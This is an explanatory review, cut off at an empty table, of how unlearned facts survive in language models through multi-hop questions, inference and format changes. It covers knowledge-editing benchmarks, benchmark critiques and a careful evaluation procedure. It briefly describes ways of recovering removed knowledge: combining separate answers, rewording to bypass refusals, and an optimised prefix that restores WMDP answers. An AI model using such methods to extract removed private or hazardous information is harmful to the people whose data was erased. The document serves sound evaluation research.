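# Indirect and multi-hop use of unlearned facts in language models

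## What does it mean to use a fact without stating it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the system around it, so that it behaves as if chosen data or facts had been absent from training. Interest in it has grown with large language models, which take in private details and copyrighted work from web-scale text. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so a developer who has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply. Developers usually check the result by asking the model for the removed fact.

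A model uses a removed fact indirectly when its behaviour depends on that fact although nobody has asked for it directly. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his personal information from a model. After unlearning, the model fails on "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" but still answers "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" with Pretoria. Neither the question nor the answer names Musk, yet the obvious way to get from Tesla to Pretoria is through him. Testing only the direct question can therefore mislead. Choi and colleagues found that indirect use often survives unlearning.

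### What removing a fact would mean

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk). A direct question, also called a single-hop question, names the subject and the relation and asks for the object. A multi-hop question needs two or more triples, where the object of one is the subject of the next. For example, answering "Where was Tesla's chief executive born?" requires both the Tesla triple and (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria). Musk is called the bridge entity because he links the two triples, though the question doesn't name him.

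The facts or texts to remove form the forget set, and those that must stay form the retain set. If the forget set in the example holds only the Tesla triple, the model should still answer "Where was Elon Musk born?" but no longer be able to get from Tesla to Pretoria. If it holds everything about Musk, the model should fail to answer both questions. Choi and colleagues leave open how many hops a removal should reach. Because facts connect to other facts, following the connections far enough could mean removing a large part of what the model contains.

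Ideally, unlearning produces a model like one never trained on the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training is partly random, so one dataset yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance, measured on either the models' weights (the numbers learned in training) or their behaviour. A model trained without F serves as a reference model because it shows which questions can be answered from the remaining data alone.

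Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive, and people outside the company that trained it often lack the training data and code. Researchers are therefore interested in approximate methods, which adjust the existing model.

Taken literally, though, the retraining standard does not guarantee that a model will forget who runs Tesla. A developer could delete every document that Musk objected to, retrain, and get a model that still answers the direct question, because many other web pages name Tesla's chief executive. That would count as success under the definition above. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this deletion of data and call the removal of facts something else, such as suppression or editing. Part of their reason is that the boundaries of a fact are unclear. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", it is unclear whether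 the model must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Researchers who study indirect use have mostly not followed this advice about terminology. They start from a list of facts, call their removal unlearning, and study the Eiffel Tower problem.

### The methods in outline

Five techniques recur in the experiments. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys them along with many others. Below, p is the probability the model now assigns to a text from the forget set, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it.

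- Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability of each text, and gradient ascent lowers log p on the forget set instead. Since log p has no lower limit, the process can run away and wreck the model.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also pushes p down, but it minimises (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a positive constant. This quantity flattens out towards zero as p falls well below p₀, so the pressure fades once the text has become unlikely, and the model degrades much more slowly.
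- Fine-tuning on the retain set is an addition to other methods. The developer adds a second term to the training objective, which rewards the model either for predicting the retained texts or for staying close to the original model's predictions on them.
- Task vectors work by subtraction. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the material to be forgotten, takes the difference in weights between the copy and the original, and subtracts that difference from the original.
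- Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on the model's hidden representations, the vectors it computes between input and output. It trains the model so that inputs about the forbidden subject produce something close to a random vector, which leaves the later layers little to work with.

All of these unlearning methods put utility at risk, meaning the knowledge and abilities the model was supposed to keep. When Choi and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, its accuracy on retained facts fell from 98.9% to 12.4%. With fine-tuning on the retain set, it stayed at 92.5%, but accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell only to 66.8%. Even on the direct test, then, unlearning often succeeds only partly at best, so a fact said to "survive" indirectly may be one the model can still state when asked directly.

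Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their designers' intent. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors are meant to remove the knowledge, while RMU is meant only to suppress it. Ren and colleagues also review a growing body of work suggesting that removal methods may in practice behave like suppression.

### The usual check

Researchers mostly test for unlearned facts with direct questions. Choi and colleagues use two common scores. Probing accuracy is the share of facts for which the correct object is the model's top prediction. ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference answer appears, in the same order, in the model's output. The two scores can differ widely. Before any unlearning, one Llama model had a probing accuracy of 99.2% and a ROUGE-L recall of 58.1% on the direct questions about the forget set.

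A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model with the lowest score may not be the closest to the ideal. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything will have a text overlap near zero, whereas a model retrained without the forget set may score higher because it can still produce partly correct answers.

A direct question tests only one way of reaching a fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes existing benchmarks as mainly single-hop and the newer multi-hop ones as largely limited to simple chains. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) point to aliases (other names for the same entity) as another route that a direct test misses.

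### Three routes

The removed fact's position in a chain of facts affects what the answer reveals. In "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", the removed fact comes first, and its object, Musk, is never named. In "Who runs the company that makes the Model S?", it comes second, so the question leaves Tesla unnamed and the answer is Musk. A filter that looks for "Tesla" in the question would miss the second case, and one that looks for "Musk" in the answer would miss the first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the two positions separately for changed facts, with 240 two-hop questions for the first and 359 for the second.

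A removed fact can also be inferred from facts that the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. The fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Together, these imply the removed fact, unless Wyatt is Camila's stepchild. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) likewise argues that a target can still be inferred while its supporting facts are intact. Unlike in the Tesla case, the removed triple itself may be entirely gone. Even deleting it perfectly would leave the inference as easy as before, so Wu and colleagues propose deep unlearning, which removes enough supporting facts to block the deduction.

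In some tasks, the fact is neither the answer nor a stated step, but knowing it helps. If a quiz lists Musk and three other people and asks which one does not head a carmaker, a model that retains the Tesla triple can rule him out and choose among the other three. Analogies can draw on a fact in the same way. Yoon and colleagues describe a broader version, which they call "derived capabilities": skills that come from the forget set and extend beyond its examples. Their example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, it might no longer reproduce those solutions but still solve new problems with the methods it learned from them. There is no single forbidden string to search for in this case, and only a comparison with a reference model could show whether the skill came at all from the removed data.

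### The model or an outsider

The model may do the inference itself, combining the facts internally or in written steps and outputting the result. Or a person or another program may collect separate answers from the model and combine them. Wu and colleagues describe a leak of the second kind, in which an adversary extracts the two facts about Xavier Ross and deduces the third. The adversary can do this even if the model is very bad at reasoning about family relationships.

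*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests whether an outsider could infer the target fact from related facts that the unlearned model still holds. It extracts those facts, with a measure of the model's confidence in each, and gives them to a second, powerful language model, which acts as an adversary and judges whether the target can still be inferred. This method suits facts that the judge could not have known beforehand. If the target is a famous fact, such as the Tesla triple, a strong judge already has it and can produce it without using the extracted facts.

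How well a remedy works also depends on whether the model or an outsider makes the inference. If the model does, training it to decline the final question may be enough for some purposes. That training does not stop an outsider, because each question the outsider asks is harmless on its own. For example, someone who learns from the model that Tesla's chief executive was born in Pretoria and also runs SpaceX can identify him without being told his name.

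### Where the problem came from: knowledge editing

Researchers first met this difficulty in knowledge editing, which aims to replace a fact rather than remove it. An editing method takes a triple, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson), and changes the model so that it gives Rishi Sunak as the object instead. For some years, the standard tests checked whether the model gave the new object, including when the prompt was paraphrased, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same.

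Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that this leaves out most of what an edit should do. Moving Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change the league he plays in and his country of residence. They call the full set of facts that an edit implicitly obliges the model to add, change or delete its ripple effect. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests it with six criteria:

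- whether logical consequences follow (a new mother brings new siblings);
- whether the edited fact combines with facts about its new object;
- whether it combines with facts that lead to its subject;
- whether it carries over to other names for the subject;
- whether other correct objects of the same relation survive;
- whether unrelated properties of the subject stay as they were.

The evaluation included only edits that had succeeded on the direct question and test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so that ignorance would not be mistaken for a failure to propagate the edit. The editing methods still averaged only 38 to 66% across models. Questions that used aliases were fairly easy, but those that involved logical consequences or combinations with other facts were much harder.

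Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the other founding benchmark, *MQuAKE*. They drew chains of two to four triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept only chains in which GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could recall every fact. ChatGPT then wrote three multi-hop questions for each chain. Finally, the researchers changed one or more facts in the chain so that the final answer changed too. For example, if an edit makes Sunak the prime minister, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should get a new answer.

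Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions, where getting any one of the three wordings right counted as correct. It could recall all the component facts, so a failed multi-hop question is poor evidence that a fact is missing. The new facts were then inserted with MEMIT, an editing method that rewrites weights in several layers. The direct success rate was 96.2%, but accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell to 7.0%. Asking the model to reason in written steps raised this only to 11.8%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods hard-code a new answer into the model without integrating it.

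*DeepEdit* (2024) found that in 998 of the 3,000 instances in MQuAKE's commonly used subset, edits belonging to other instances contradicted the answer labeled correct. Zhong and colleagues repaired the subset in September 2024. The figures above are less affected by this problem than results from thousands of simultaneous edits, because they come from runs that applied each instance's edits separately, where such conflicts cannot arise.

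### From a stale answer to a leak

An edited model that fails a multi-hop question may output the old answer, refuse, or produce nonsense. Editing benchmarks count all three equally as failures. For unlearning, however, a refusal is more or less what the developer wanted, nonsense is damage to utility, and only the old answer discloses anything.

The poor scores in editing therefore cannot simply be treated as leakage rates. Cohen and colleagues sampled and sorted 200 failed questions from each of several edited models. With ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single layer, the old object appeared in 27% of the failures for GPT-2, 24% for GPT-NeoX and 20.5% for LLaMA. In the rest, the model abstained or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

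Edited models are more likely to give the old answer to multi-hop questions than to direct ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, describe a model edited to give Hartford as the capital of Spain. It answers Hartford when asked directly, but Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Across the 3,000-instance subset of MQuAKE, GPT-J edited with a method called PMET gave the new answer to 11.2% of the questions and the old one to 30.0%. The unedited model had given the old answer to 39.6%, so editing removed only about a quarter of those answers. When the edited fact came late in the chain, the share of old answers fell only from 44.3% to 41.9%.

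A likely reason is that editing adds the new fact without removing the old one. For example, a model edited to change the president of the United States from Obama to Biden may still name Michelle as the president's wife. In *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly edited models still favoured the old object on the direct prompt, and found that this correlated with how often they returned the old multi-hop answer. They also tested the effect of suppressing the old object. GPT-J edited with ROME gave the old answer to 18.4% of the multi-hop questions and the new one to 14.6%. Adding a suppression step reduced the old answers to 13.0% and raised the new ones to 24.0%, so erasure helped but was far from complete.

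In editing, a leftover of this kind seems like a nuisance, since a model that still names the old capital of Spain is out of date but reveals no secret. In unlearning, the leftover is what somebody asked to have removed, and the developer may already have told that person it is gone, based on the model's answer to a direct question. Choi and colleagues adapted MQuAKE from editing to unlearning by discarding the edits, making models unlearn some of the original facts, and asking the original multi-hop questions again.

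## What does a correct indirect answer prove?

A correct answer to an indirect question proves very little on its own. Asked where Tesla's CEO was born, a model that has supposedly unlearned who runs Tesla may answer "Pretoria" because it still has that fact. But it may also be guessing, or it may have learned to associate Tesla with Pretoria from other text. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the fact is gone, because models often fail multi-hop questions even when they can recall each fact in the chain when asked directly. To interpret either result, a researcher needs to know what the model could do before unlearning and how a model that never learned the fact would answer.

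### Why direct questions understate what is left

Unlearning methods train a model on particular texts. A model trained on questions paired with refusals learns to refuse such questions, and one trained to make certain sentences less likely learns to avoid those sentences. Neither kind of training necessarily changes what the model does when the same fact comes up in another form.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, used facts about 200 famous people to measure how much unlearning reduced the probability of the correct answer in different question formats. A model may stop answering "When was Stephen King born?" but still fill in the year in a sentence with a gap, or pick 1947 from a list. Rejection tuning, which trains a model to give replies like "I don't know", reduced the probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and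 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on ordinary text reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice. They attribute the smaller effect on multiple choice to the form of the answer, because training makes "1947" less likely in text about King but does not target the letter, such as "A", that answers a multiple-choice question.

Part of this gap comes from the format. With four options, a model that has no information about King still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%, so the probability cannot fall as far as it can for a written answer. But this floor is too low to explain the results. If the original model gave the right letter a probability of 80%, removing all its information about King would lower that to 25%, a reduction of 69%.

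Rewording the answer has a similar effect. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to unlearn some of them, called the forget set. After unlearning, the model still assigned up to 17.5% probability to rephrased answers. One method had a better ROUGE score than a model trained without the forget set, but did not adequately lower the probability of the answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the term "spurious unlearning" for cases where the scores indicate success but the model still conveys the sensitive information in other words.

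### The case against the benchmarks

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that the standard tests make unlearning look more successful than it is and are sometimes misleading. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 they surveyed, 82% used separate sets of questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep. Real questions often involve both, so Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the benchmarks, of a kind an ordinary user might make without intending to attack the model.

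One TOFU experiment put questions about a forgotten author and a retained author into the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten author failed to identify him and got the other author right, which is the ideal result. A model trained to refuse questions about the forget set declined to answer either question. A third model used ECO, a method that classifies each prompt as forget or retain and corrupts the model's input if the prompt is classified as forget. It answered both questions and named the forgotten author. Across 400 such pairs, the refusal-trained model and ECO both scored much worse on the retained question than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent's score on retained questions changed less, but it was lower to begin with.

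A multi-hop question that depends on a removed fact also mixes forget-set and retain-set knowledge, since the other facts in the chain usually belong to the retain set. A method that sorts prompts into two classes has no correct class for such a question.

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can do very well on a benchmark without removing anything. They wrote a filter that replaces the output with an apology whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or the answer. It blocked 99.7 to 100% of TOFU's forget questions and none of the retained ones. The filter would not block a question that describes the author without naming him and asks where he was born. An early version of ECO had a subtler problem on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its classifier relied on the standard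 phrase the testing software puts before every question. Without that phrase, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than chance.

Later work has mostly supported this criticism. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built combined questions for four popular benchmarks and found that existing methods did much worse on them than on the original tests. Plain gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from the forget set of MUSE, an unlearning benchmark based on news articles and books. They found that its questions covered only 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books.

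Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that tests can also err in the opposite direction, making unlearning look worse than it is. They say this can happen because the test itself may supply information or reward something other than knowledge. They propose that a test should add as little information as possible and reflect how people will really use the model. Both principles apply to indirect questions, which are easier than direct ones to get right for the wrong reason.

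### How to run a sound test

The following procedure combines precautions from several of these papers.

1. **Choose facts that the original model knew.** The researcher asks about each fact directly and keeps only those the model gets right. Otherwise, a later failure may have nothing to do with unlearning. Jiang and colleagues' results show how much this matters. After a version of gradient ascent, a model gave the full reference answer to 3,702 of 69,609 questions about news articles, which looks like almost complete forgetting. But before unlearning it had managed only 4,688, so the count fell by just 21%.

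2. **Confirm that the original model could answer the indirect question.** Knowing the component facts is not enough, as GPT-J's failures on MQuAKE showed. The answer should also be one that a user would actually see. Before unlearning, the Llama model that Choi and colleagues tested had a probing accuracy of 98.1% on multi-hop questions involving the forget set, but its written answers had a ROUGE-L recall of only 29.2%. Selecting questions by the first score alone would let in many that the model did not answer well in practice.

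3. **Confirm that the direct question now fails.** It should fail in several wordings and formats, given how much the format mattered in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Facts that the model can still state are ordinary failures of removal, and the researcher should report them separately.

4. **Ask the indirect question.** The researcher should also ask about the retained facts in the chain, since the model may have lost one of those instead. A second set of multi-hop questions, built entirely from retained facts, shows whether the model can still chain facts at all.

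5. **Ask a reference model the same questions.** Its score shows how often a model gets the answer right without having had the forget set.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that the last step is the hardest to carry out because retraining is so expensive, and that most studies rely on substitutes. Thaker and colleagues recommend using facts the model learned in a late, small round of fine-tuning. Researchers can then repeat just that round without the forget set, which gives them a proper reference model at a reasonable cost. However, facts learned this way may behave differently from those absorbed from thousands of web pages.

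A single reference model may also be unrepresentative, because training is partly random. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten reference models from different random starting points and checked whether an unlearned model fell outside the range of those ten. They studied the internal representations of image classifiers, but the same approach would work for a language model's answers. They conclude that a model outside the range differs detectably from a retrained one, but they do not conclude that a model inside it is equivalent to one. Whether retraining is also the right ideal for unlearning is a separate dispute.

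### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer picks 200 facts that the original model could both state directly and use to answer an indirect question. After unlearning, the model fails the direct question for 160 of them. The developer sets aside the other 40, which the model can still state directly. The unlearned model correctly answers 48 of the remaining 160 indirect questions, or 30%.

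A reference model that never saw the forget set answers 20% of the same questions correctly (32 questions), so the unlearned model's score of 30% does not show that it still uses 30% of the facts. Its excess over the reference model is 10 percentage points, or 16 questions.

This excess slightly understates the share of facts that are still usable, because the model would have got some of those questions right anyway. Let s be the share of facts that the model can still use. Suppose it answers correctly whenever it can use the fact, and otherwise does as well as the reference model. Its expected score is then

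s + (1 − s) × 0.20 = 0.30

which gives

s = (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

So the best estimate is that 20 of the 160 facts, or 12.5%, are still usable. Those give 20 correct answers, and 20% of the other 140 gives 28 more, for a total of 48.

The estimate is an imprecise average and doesn't identify which 20 facts are left. Treating the two models' scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of just above zero to about 19 points for the 10-point excess. The developer can improve on this by comparing the models question by question and using several reference models and several indirect questions per fact. Still, reporting only that "the model answered 30% of the indirect questions" would have been off by more than a factor of two.

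### Correct answers that do not need the removed fact

Guessing is the simplest explanation for the reference model's 20%. Choi and colleagues give an example of this, although they present it for a different purpose. They asked a Llama model which continent the country of Castres Olympique, a French rugby club, is in. Before any unlearning, the model replied that the United Kingdom is in Europe, which gave the right continent for the wrong country. (The question was awkwardly worded, and the model may have taken it to be about where rugby comes from.) Removing the fact that the club is French could hardly have affected this answer, since the model had not used that fact. But a test that scores only the final answer would count "Europe" as a success before unlearning and as a leak afterwards.

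After unlearning by gradient ascent with fine-tuning on the retain set, the same model wrote that the country was France and the continent Europe. This is much stronger evidence of a leak than "Europe" alone, because there are far more countries than continents. If the fact to be removed was that the club is French, the model stated it as a step toward the answer. Researchers can reduce the problem of guessing by choosing questions with many possible answers and by reading any intermediate steps the model writes out.

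In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) also checked whether a model gave the same answer when key details were removed from the question. One of their prompts asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should work out that the year was 1984, and from that reach the United States. They also gave the model one version with her name replaced by "the person" and another that didn't mention a birth. If the model still answered "the United States", they dropped the question, because the model may simply have been giving a common answer to questions about countries.

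A model can also use patterns in the benchmark to guess. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. Since it could not have known facts about these authors, it must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's authors and answers were made up. An unlearned model that does better than chance on such questions may be using the same regularities. The right comparison is therefore a reference model fine-tuned on the retained authors, which will also have learned these regularities.

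#### Shortcuts from the subject to the final answer

A model may also have learned to associate the final answer directly with the subject of the question. Text about Scarlett Johansson often mentions the United States, so the model can connect the two without working out when she was born or where the Olympics were held that year. Removing her name from the prompt does not detect this shortcut, because the shortcut depends on her name.

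To avoid this shortcut, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose subject and final answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also found that in an earlier dataset of multi-hop questions about celebrities, 85% of the subject-answer pairs appeared together in at least one document of a public training corpus. One shared document makes a shortcut possible, but the model may have learned nothing from it. Still, models scored about a third as high on questions chosen with these precautions as on a comparable set chosen without them.

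In the Tesla example, an article about Musk's childhood might mention both Tesla and Pretoria, and a model trained on it could link the two directly. If the article is in the retain set, the reference model will have learned the link too, and the comparison will cancel it out. If it is in the forget set, the reference model won't have the link, so the unlearned model's extra correct answers will show that something from the forget set is left. But what is left may be the association between Tesla and Pretoria rather than the fact that Musk runs Tesla. The difference matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether the model still chains the removed fact with others, though it may not matter much to Musk, who wanted his personal information removed.

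#### Facts repeated in the retain set

Sometimes a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set. Jiang and colleagues converted MUSE's forget and retain texts into triples and looked for exact matches. In the news data, 31.7% of the facts in the forget set also occurred in the retain set, as did 33.7% in the books data. A model retrained on the retain set could have learned these facts, so an unlearned model that knows them has not necessarily failed.

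When Jiang and colleagues removed the repeated facts from the news test, the number of cases flagged as remaining knowledge fell by 71 to 73%, counting answers that contained the full reference text. Much of this drop came from the test shrinking from 126,224 questions to 69,609, but the flagged share of questions still fell by about half, for example from 14.4% to 7.0% for the task vector method. The matching is rough in both directions, because exact matches miss facts that the two sets express differently, and a manual check found that only 76% of the triples extracted from the news articles and 61% of those from the books were accurate.

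Researchers who test indirect questions should check the retain set for the removed fact and for any text that links the two ends of the chain. For example, a retained sentence containing the phrase "Tesla's chief executive, who was born in Pretoria" reveals the two-hop answer without naming Musk.

#### Forced-choice scoring

The score on a multiple-choice test depends heavily on how the researcher reads off the answer. Feng and colleagues put a specially optimised string of text before WMDP's biology questions to test whether it would restore unlearned knowledge. When they took the most probable of the four letters as the answer, accuracy was 53.9%, nearly that of the model before unlearning. When they let the model write freely and checked what it wrote, accuracy was 26.3%. Judged by the first figure, unlearning had mostly failed, but the second gives little evidence that the model could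 give anyone the information.

This and Ye and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions reveal knowledge which direct questions miss can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so a faint trace of a fact may be enough for a model to favour the correct option. Even if the trace is real, it may be of little use to someone without a list of four candidates. A multiple-choice question also includes the correct answer among its options, which goes against Feng and colleagues' principle of adding as little information as possible. If the options for "Where was Tesla's chief executive born?" include Pretoria, a model that knows only that Musk was born there and is somehow involved with Tesla has a good chance of picking it.

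Free-text answers are therefore the better main measure of what a model discloses. Multiple choice is useful as a more sensitive test for traces if the researcher compares the score with a reference model's score on the same options rather than assuming a 25% baseline.

### Wrong answers from models that still have the fact

A low score on indirect questions may only mean that the model is bad at chaining facts. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models that knew both component facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 7.6% of the two-hop questions right without writing any intermediate steps, and 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. The results also depended on the type of bridge entity, which is the entity that links the two facts. Without written steps, GPT-4o combined the facts in 84.5% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5.7% when it was a year.

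If a developer had tested such a model on removed birth years and required an immediate answer, the model would have failed almost every question, whether or not unlearning had worked. Using only indirect questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning helps avoid this, but it may leave few questions to test. Allowing written steps makes the test more sensitive but also changes what it measures, because a model that writes "Tesla's chief executive is Elon Musk" as its first step has stated the removed fact directly.

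Unlearning can also damage the ability to chain facts. Choi and colleagues varied the size of the forget set between 1% and 10% of their facts. With NPO and fine-tuning on the retain set, the Llama model's probing accuracy on multi-hop questions involving removed facts fell from 92.3% to 79.6% as the forget set grew. Accuracy on multi-hop questions involving only retained facts fell by almost the same amount, from 96.7% to 84.1%. As Choi and colleagues point out, the model was probably losing knowledge in general, rather than only the removed facts.

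The worked example shows how much such damage can hide. Suppose the unlearned model now answers only 60% of comparable questions built from retained facts, although it answered all of them before. If it is equally unreliable with the removed facts it can still use, the equation becomes

0.60 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.30

and s is 0.25. The same 48 correct answers now imply that 40 facts are still usable, twice the earlier estimate. This assumes that the damage affected both kinds of question equally and left the model's guessing as good as the reference model's, and neither is certain. At the extreme, a model that outputs only gibberish passes any test that counts correct answers.

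Even where a refusal is all the developer needs, it does not show that the fact is gone, and rewording the question may get past it. The refusal also may not be a response to the removed fact. Thaker and colleagues' model declined to answer paired questions about two authors, although it had retained one of the facts requested and could state it when asked separately.

Some unlearning methods can also make a model fail on questions that contain particular words, without explicitly refusing. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary exam questions on subjects unrelated to the forget set and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearned material. This should have made the questions easier, if anything, and the original model generally did better. But the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28%, to near random guessing. A model like this might fail "What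 is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" just because the word "Tesla" disrupts it. A researcher can check by asking a harmless question about the company, such as what it makes. If the model fails that too, its failure to answer "Pretoria" is not evidence that it has lost the link to Musk.

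## Do unlearned models answer multi-hop questions that need a removed fact?

Unlearned models often still answer multi-hop questions that need a removed fact, though less reliably than before unlearning. In four sets of experiments, all on small open models, common unlearning methods damaged direct answers much more than multi-hop ones. It is harder to say how often a model uses a fact it can no longer state, because in some of these experiments the models could still answer many of the direct questions.

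### The first measurements

Choi and colleagues describe their October 2024 paper as the first to study the unlearning of multi-hop knowledge. They put 1, 5 or 10% of MQuAKE's original facts in the forget set, leaving out any fact that appeared in more than two multi-hop questions. A multi-hop question counted as a forget question if its chain contained a removed fact. The 10% version has 1,046 facts to forget and 1,036 multi-hop questions that depend on them. These chains average 2.3 facts, of which one is in the forget set.

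Choi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, a smaller model from Microsoft. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains a model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the correct answer. Their main score was probing accuracy, which checks only the model's top prediction.

Used alone, all three methods made both models unusable after one pass through the data. NPO reduced Llama's probing accuracy on direct questions to 11.0% for the forget set and 14.1% for the retain set, and Llama's written answers contained nothing correct. The unusable Llama models still had a probing accuracy of 10 to 32% on multi-hop forget questions, so a score in that range is not evidence of usable knowledge.

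Adding fine-tuning on the retain set kept the models working. The table shows probing accuracy, in percent, when the forget set contains 5% of the facts.

| Model and method | Direct, removed | Multi-hop, removed | Direct, retained | Multi-hop, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 66.8 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| DPO + retain set | 65.4 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
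| NPO + retain set | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi, original | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 34.9 | 80.9 | 65.8 | 85.3 |
| DPO + retain set | 38.8 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 95.1 |
| NPO + retain set | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

With NPO, Llama's accuracy fell by 32 points on direct questions about removed facts but by only 8 on the multi-hop questions. Some of each drop was general damage, since accuracy on retained facts also fell. Subtracting the general damage leaves a loss specific to the removed facts of about 28 points on direct questions and 5 on multi-hop questions.

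The contrast is starker for Phi, whose multi-hop accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.5% even though NPO cut its direct accuracy by more than half. The fine-tuning probably made Phi better at multi-hop questions in general, rather than teaching it anything about the removed facts. Its accuracy on retained multi-hop questions also rose, and Choi and colleagues suggest that it had been undertrained on this dataset.

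In written answers, Phi's ROUGE-L recall on removed facts fell by about half after NPO on both direct questions (from 80.4% to 39.3%) and multi-hop ones (from 52.6% to 26.9%). But recall on multi-hop questions about retained facts also fell, from 53.8% to 31.9%, so most of the multi-hop loss was again general damage. Llama's recall on multi-hop questions about removed facts hardly changed, from 29.2% before NPO to 29.1% after.

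The main weakness of this experiment is that Llama's top prediction was still the correct object for two-thirds of the removed facts, so a direct test might have found many of the same leaks.

### Longer chains

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, presented at a 2025 conference and posted online in March 2026, Shah and colleagues were much more successful at making models forget facts when asked about them directly. They also based their questions on what each model knew rather than on a fixed dataset. Their procedure for Stephen King is as follows.

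1. A program asks the original model a range of questions about King. A language model then turns the answers into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining).
2. The program asks about each new entity in turn, which leads from *The Shining* to its protagonist, Jack Torrance. To stop the graph from growing too fast, each level adds only a fixed fraction of the number of entities added by the level before. With that fraction at 0.8, the average graph had about 58 entities at a depth of one step, 104 at two and 141 at three.
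3. The original model rates how relevant each triple is to King, and the program drops the irrelevant ones. The model also judges whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", mean the same person.
4. The program turns paths through the graph into questions. A one-hop question is "Who wrote The Shining?", and a two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance. A three-hop question describes Torrance only as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel.

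Building a graph takes 228 to 1,942 calls to the model, but researchers can reuse the graph for every unlearning method. The approach works less well for obscure or highly technical subjects, because models answer open questions about them inconsistently.

Shah and colleagues took their targets from RWKU, a benchmark that covers 200 famous people, and tried to remove everything about each target. They compared 12 methods. Nine were gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone or with either of two ways of protecting retained knowledge. The others were task vectors, a prompt telling the model that it no longer knows the person, and unlearning via logit difference (ULD). ULD trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts a multiple of its raw output scores from the main model's, which makes answers that the assistant has learned less likely.

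The next table gives average accuracy across the 12 methods, in percent. The figures in brackets are the shares of the original accuracy that remained.

| Model and targets | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
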